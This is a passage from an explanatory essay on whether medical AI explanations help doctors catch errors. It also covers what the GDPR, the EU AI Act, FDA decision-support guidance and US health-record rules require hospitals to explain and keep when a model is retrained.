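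In the skin study, both doctors and lay people did worse on cases the model got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. The I3LUNG doctors always made their own prediction first, so doctors in a clinic that displays the output as soon as they open the file may accept wrong advice more often than the I3LUNG doctors did. Requiring an initial judgement would also leave a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the model's answer.

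### Testing the model instead

If explanations do so little to help doctors catch errors, it may be better to spend the effort on testing the system. The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were justified in using both drugs because experience and trials had shown that they worked. London argues that we should likewise carefully establish how accurate and reliable a medical AI system is for a particular use. Demanding an explanation could even harm patients if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate system.

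Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT who later took part in the skin study, and two colleagues made the related argument in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain a single decision. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, and doctors tend to assume the model responded to what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi's group instead proposes "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models", as quoted by Nicolson and colleagues. This means testing a model on new patients, both from the hospitals that supplied its training data and from elsewhere. The group still considers explanations useful to developers looking for faults in a model.

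I3LUNG's SHAP charts looked medically sensible, with poor general fitness and metastases counting against long survival. The model's predictions of disease control had an AUC of 0.71 in new patients from the centres that had supplied the training data, but only 0.55, little better than chance, in Chicago, which had supplied none. A doctor in Chicago could have studied many plausible charts without discovering this, because each chart shows how the model reached a prediction, not whether such predictions come true. Validation exposed the problem by comparing the predictions with the outcomes of 251 patients.

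Part of the wider dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that explanation has no universal definition and that its form depends on the data and the setting. The objection to heat maps is strongest where nobody can name what the model responded to, so it is weaker for a system like the I3LUNG tool, which adds up nine named characteristics.

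### Errors in one patient's record

The main reply to London and Ghassemi is that measuring a system's average performance can't detect an error in an individual patient's record. Hospitals test their blood analysers regularly, but staff still check the name on each tube, because even a perfect analyser will give the wrong result for a patient if the tube contains someone else's blood. An aspirin tablet, by contrast, stays the same even if the patient's file contains a mistake.

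If 1% of patients have an error in their record that reverses a system's advice, 100 out of 10,000 patients receive the wrong advice. If the hospital's test data contain the same kind of error, the system's accuracy figure already includes these cases, but it doesn't show which patients are affected. In the chemotherapy example, seeing CRP's contribution might remind a doctor of the patient's chest infection, while knowing that the system is right for 80% of patients would not prompt her to look.

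Missing data cause a similar problem. In the I3LUNG usability study, PD-L1 results were unavailable for 12 of the 100 patients, and the software filled such gaps with estimates based on the patients' other data. A chart could therefore show a contribution from a PD-L1 value that nobody had measured. Doctors can take this into account only if the explanation marks the value as an estimate. They also need to know that the model doesn't use age or other illnesses, although both were among the 227 characteristics that the oncologists first selected. Otherwise, they may assume that the prediction already reflects a patient's heart disease.

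It is still uncertain how often explanations lead doctors to find errors like these. The experiments on wrong advice mostly tested whether people notice a model's mistakes, not whether they notice errors in a patient's data. Explanations may also persuade doctors to accept wrong advice. If they help doctors catch 30 of the 100 record errors but persuade them to accept wrong advice for another 40 patients, they do more harm than good, unless they also lead doctors to follow enough good advice that they would otherwise have rejected.

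A defender of validation could add that checking a record doesn't require an explanation of the model. Software can flag a laboratory result that differs sharply from earlier ones, and a hospital can show the doctor every input with its date and source. Such a list would probably be enough for nine characteristics. When there are 350, contributions could show the doctor which entries to check first, but only if a few contributions stand out.

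## What law and regulators require to be explained and recorded

Suppose the hospital with the two-marker relapse model advised a patient in March 2026 to have treatment. She had marker A but not marker B, and version 1 of the model put her risk at 25.0%, above the 20% threshold. The hospital retrained the model that summer. In December she has lasting side effects and asks why the hospital recommended the treatment. Version 2 gives the same record a risk of 13.0%, so if a doctor generates an explanation from the current model, it will explain a recommendation against treatment instead of the one she received.

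Whether the law entitles the patient to a better explanation depends on where she lives, what kind of software the hospital used and how much her doctor relied on it. This section describes the rules in force in early October 2026.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them. When an organisation makes an automated decision about someone, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

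A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's answer.

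The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used, and the firm can't refuse on the grounds that the calculation is complex. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither the algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

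This last suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The hospital could tell our patient that without marker A, her risk in March would have been 11.9% and the system would not have advised treatment. The Court's requirements are harder to combine when a model uses a broad record. A list of all 350 characteristics in the Essen cancer network would not be concise, but a short counterfactual leaves out most of them. A display that shows group totals first and lets the reader open the full list might satisfy both requirements.

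The Vienna court had also asked whether the firm must disclose how much each input influenced the score. The Court of Justice did not include this as a separate requirement in its answer, so the ruling does not clearly require firms to calculate each input's contribution.

The most useful words in the ruling for our patient are "actually applied". The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the score it had sent, the firm had to explain how it reached the real one. A hospital that used version 2 to explain the March advice would be in much the same position, because its explanation would contradict the decision.

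The ruling also limits when a company can refuse to explain a decision by citing trade secrets. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The developer of a commercial medical model may therefore be able to withhold some details, but it can't withhold everything just by calling the model secret.

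### When a doctor reviews the advice

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision about cancer treatment is clearly significant, so the difficult question is whether it still counts as solely automated if a doctor approved it.

In SCHUFA, an earlier credit case, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

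If our patient's doctor read her file, considered her other illnesses and then agreed with the model, the doctor probably made the decision, and Article 15(1)(h) would not apply. If the doctor approved forty recommendations in ten minutes, a court could well conclude that the model had decided. Many real cases will fall between these two. The I3LUNG experts made their own predictions first but often switched to the tool's prediction, even when it was wrong. It is uncertain whether a court would find that they drew strongly on the tool, because both rulings concerned credit.

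The rate at which doctors agree with a model doesn't show whether they checked its recommendations, because they would also often agree with a good model after checking carefully. A note of what the doctor thought before seeing the recommendation would be better evidence.

Hospitals have a strong reason to leave the decision to a doctor. Under Article 22(4) of the GDPR, a solely automated decision may use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. Having a doctor decide avoids this restriction, but the hospital may then not have to explain the model.

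The patient can still use her ordinary right of access to see her data and have errors corrected. In the credit case, the Court treated the profile the firm had created as something the woman could ask to see. By the same reasoning, the patient should be able to obtain the 25.0% risk estimate if the hospital still has it, even if a doctor made the decision.

### The AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under a law listed in Annex I. The medical device law is listed there and requires such an assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions, so the relapse model would normally be high-risk under Annex I.

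The European Commission's *Article 13* applies to both kinds of high-risk system. It requires developers to supply clear instructions and to make the system transparent enough for its deployer, here the hospital, to understand the output and use it appropriately. This may help a doctor answer the patient, but the article gives the patient no rights.

Article 13 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which may include software for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

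It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Versions 1 and 2 have the same inputs and structure, so a developer could argue that the design is unchanged. But the update reversed the advice for every patient with only one of the two markers.

The duties for medical devices may also become narrower before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already provide equivalent protection, and it can limit Article 13 and several other articles in those cases. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, a change the July regulation did not make.

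Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so a doctor's involvement does not remove the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 is relevant only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation.

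However, Article 86 of the AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, which has few medical uses. It includes triage of emergency patients, decisions on eligibility for public healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, but not treatment recommendations. Our patient may therefore have no right to an explanation under the AI Act, because the software recommends treatment, or under the GDPR, if her doctor made the decision. If a triage system had sent her to the back of the queue, Article 86 could cover her even if a nurse had confirmed the result.

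Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed parts of Chapter III of the Act but did not delay Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* places in Chapter IX. However, the exemption for systems already on the market covers the Act's duties in general, so the right granted by Article 86 seems unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

### American rules for decision support

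The United States has no general federal equivalent to these rights. Its rules on medical software mostly cover what developers must show regulators and doctors.

A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, is the current guidance on which software qualifies for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (the statute's wording, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy), so that she does not rely primarily on them.

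To meet this last condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the software should give the professional relevant information about the patient and point out what is known and unknown. A missing laboratory result would be an example of an unknown. Neither summary mentions explaining how much each patient characteristic contributed to the recommendation.

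A doctor could easily review the basis for advice from the chemotherapy model that uses three characteristics, but could hardly do so for a network like the one in Essen, so the FDA would probably regulate such a network as a device. Device regulation would not oblige anyone to explain the network's advice to a patient. Reviewability is a condition for avoiding device regulation, and developers can sell software that doesn't meet it if they follow the rules for devices.

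The word "basis" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the medical grounds for a recommendation or the characteristics that influenced the model. A language model's citations can give the doctor medical grounds to check even if the citations had no effect on its advice. If such grounds are enough, software could meet the condition without giving a faithful explanation.

The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. A doctor who has to respond to a sepsis alert within minutes may have no time to review its basis, while one planning chemotherapy usually has days. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance does not address software for patients, so it offers little help with products such as ChatGPT's health features.

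### Planned changes to an approved model

If the relapse model is a device, its developer normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed developers to get certain changes approved in advance. The developer submits a predetermined change control plan, describing the intended changes, how it will test them and what their effects could be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

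For example, a plan might allow retraining every six months on recent patients if the inputs stay the same and the AUC does not fall below 0.80. Version 2 could easily meet those conditions, so the plan would protect our patient only if it also required the developer to compare the two versions' advice for individual patients.

Software that is exempt from device regulation needs no such plan, so its developer can retrain it without asking the FDA.

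### Disclosure in health record systems

Other American rules apply to electronic health record systems certified by the federal government. Developers must disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says these include the tool's developer, its intended use, unsuitable uses, a description of the training data, and the dates of its release and any revision. Users must be able to open a plain-language description from within the record system.

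The revision date matters most in December. If the tool was revised in July, the doctor can see from the date that an explanation from the current tool may not apply to the advice from March. The other attributes describe the tool in general and would not show that marker A was the main reason for this patient's result.

The government now proposes to "fully remove" the requirements for these descriptions, also known as model cards, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the official page for the proposed rule. The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026. If it becomes final, this change would take effect on the final rule's effective date, according to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*.

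The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that one reason the agency gives for proposing to abolish model cards is a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The California Attorney General (2026) compares model cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. Clinicians in the Dutch interviews asked for some of the information that model cards contain, particularly about the patients in the training data. The interviews do not refute the agency's argument, but they are a reason to test model cards before abolishing them.

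### What someone must have kept since March

To answer the patient properly, the hospital needs version 1 and her data as they stood in March, or an explanation it saved at the time. None of the rules above clearly requires all of this.

| Rules | March version of the model | Patient's inputs | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No explicit duty to keep it | Right to see data still held | No explicit duty |
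| AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Developer keeps technical documentation for ten years | Possibly in logs, for at least six months | No explicit duty |
| EU medical device law | Manufacturer keeps technical documentation for at least ten years | No | No |
| FDA rules for devices | Manufacturer keeps design records for the device's lifetime, at least two years | No | No |
| FDA exemption for decision support | No | No | No |
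| US source attributes | Revision date, but no copy of the model | No | No |
| Medical records laws | No | Usually, for years | Only if they are part of the patient's file |

Technical documentation may describe the model's training data, design and test results without including the weights 0.9 and 0.1, so it may not be enough to run the model. A manufacturer with a good quality system will probably have archived the released software too, but the patient has no direct right to make the manufacturer run her data through an old version.

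The logs required by the AI Act might not help either. Hospitals and developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the hospital advised treatment on 15 March, it could delete the log in mid-September, three months before the patient asks. The Act also doesn't require a treatment model's log to include every input, or how much any input contributed to the recommendation. For medical devices, the Commission may limit the developer's duty to keep logs, but not the hospital's.

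Medical records laws help more with the inputs, because hospitals generally have to keep patients' files for years. But running version 1 on the current file could give a different result, because the model may have used an estimate in place of a missing test and staff may have corrected the file since March.

The GDPR provides the best argument that the hospital should have kept more, at least if the decision was automated. A hospital cannot explain the procedure "actually applied" if it has overwritten the model and saved no explanation. The Court of Justice held that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain a decision, and a court might also reject the loss of the old model as an excuse. But the Court did not rule on lost models, and the GDPR also requires organisations not to keep personal data for longer than necessary.

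The hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the explanation in the patient's file when it gives the advice. The file would show that version 1 estimated a risk of 25.0%, that the threshold was 20%, and that marker A added 0.9 to the log-odds compared with a patient who had neither marker. The rules on keeping medical records would then generally cover the explanation, and the patient could ask for a copy under the GDPR or, in the United States, the federal health privacy law HIPAA.
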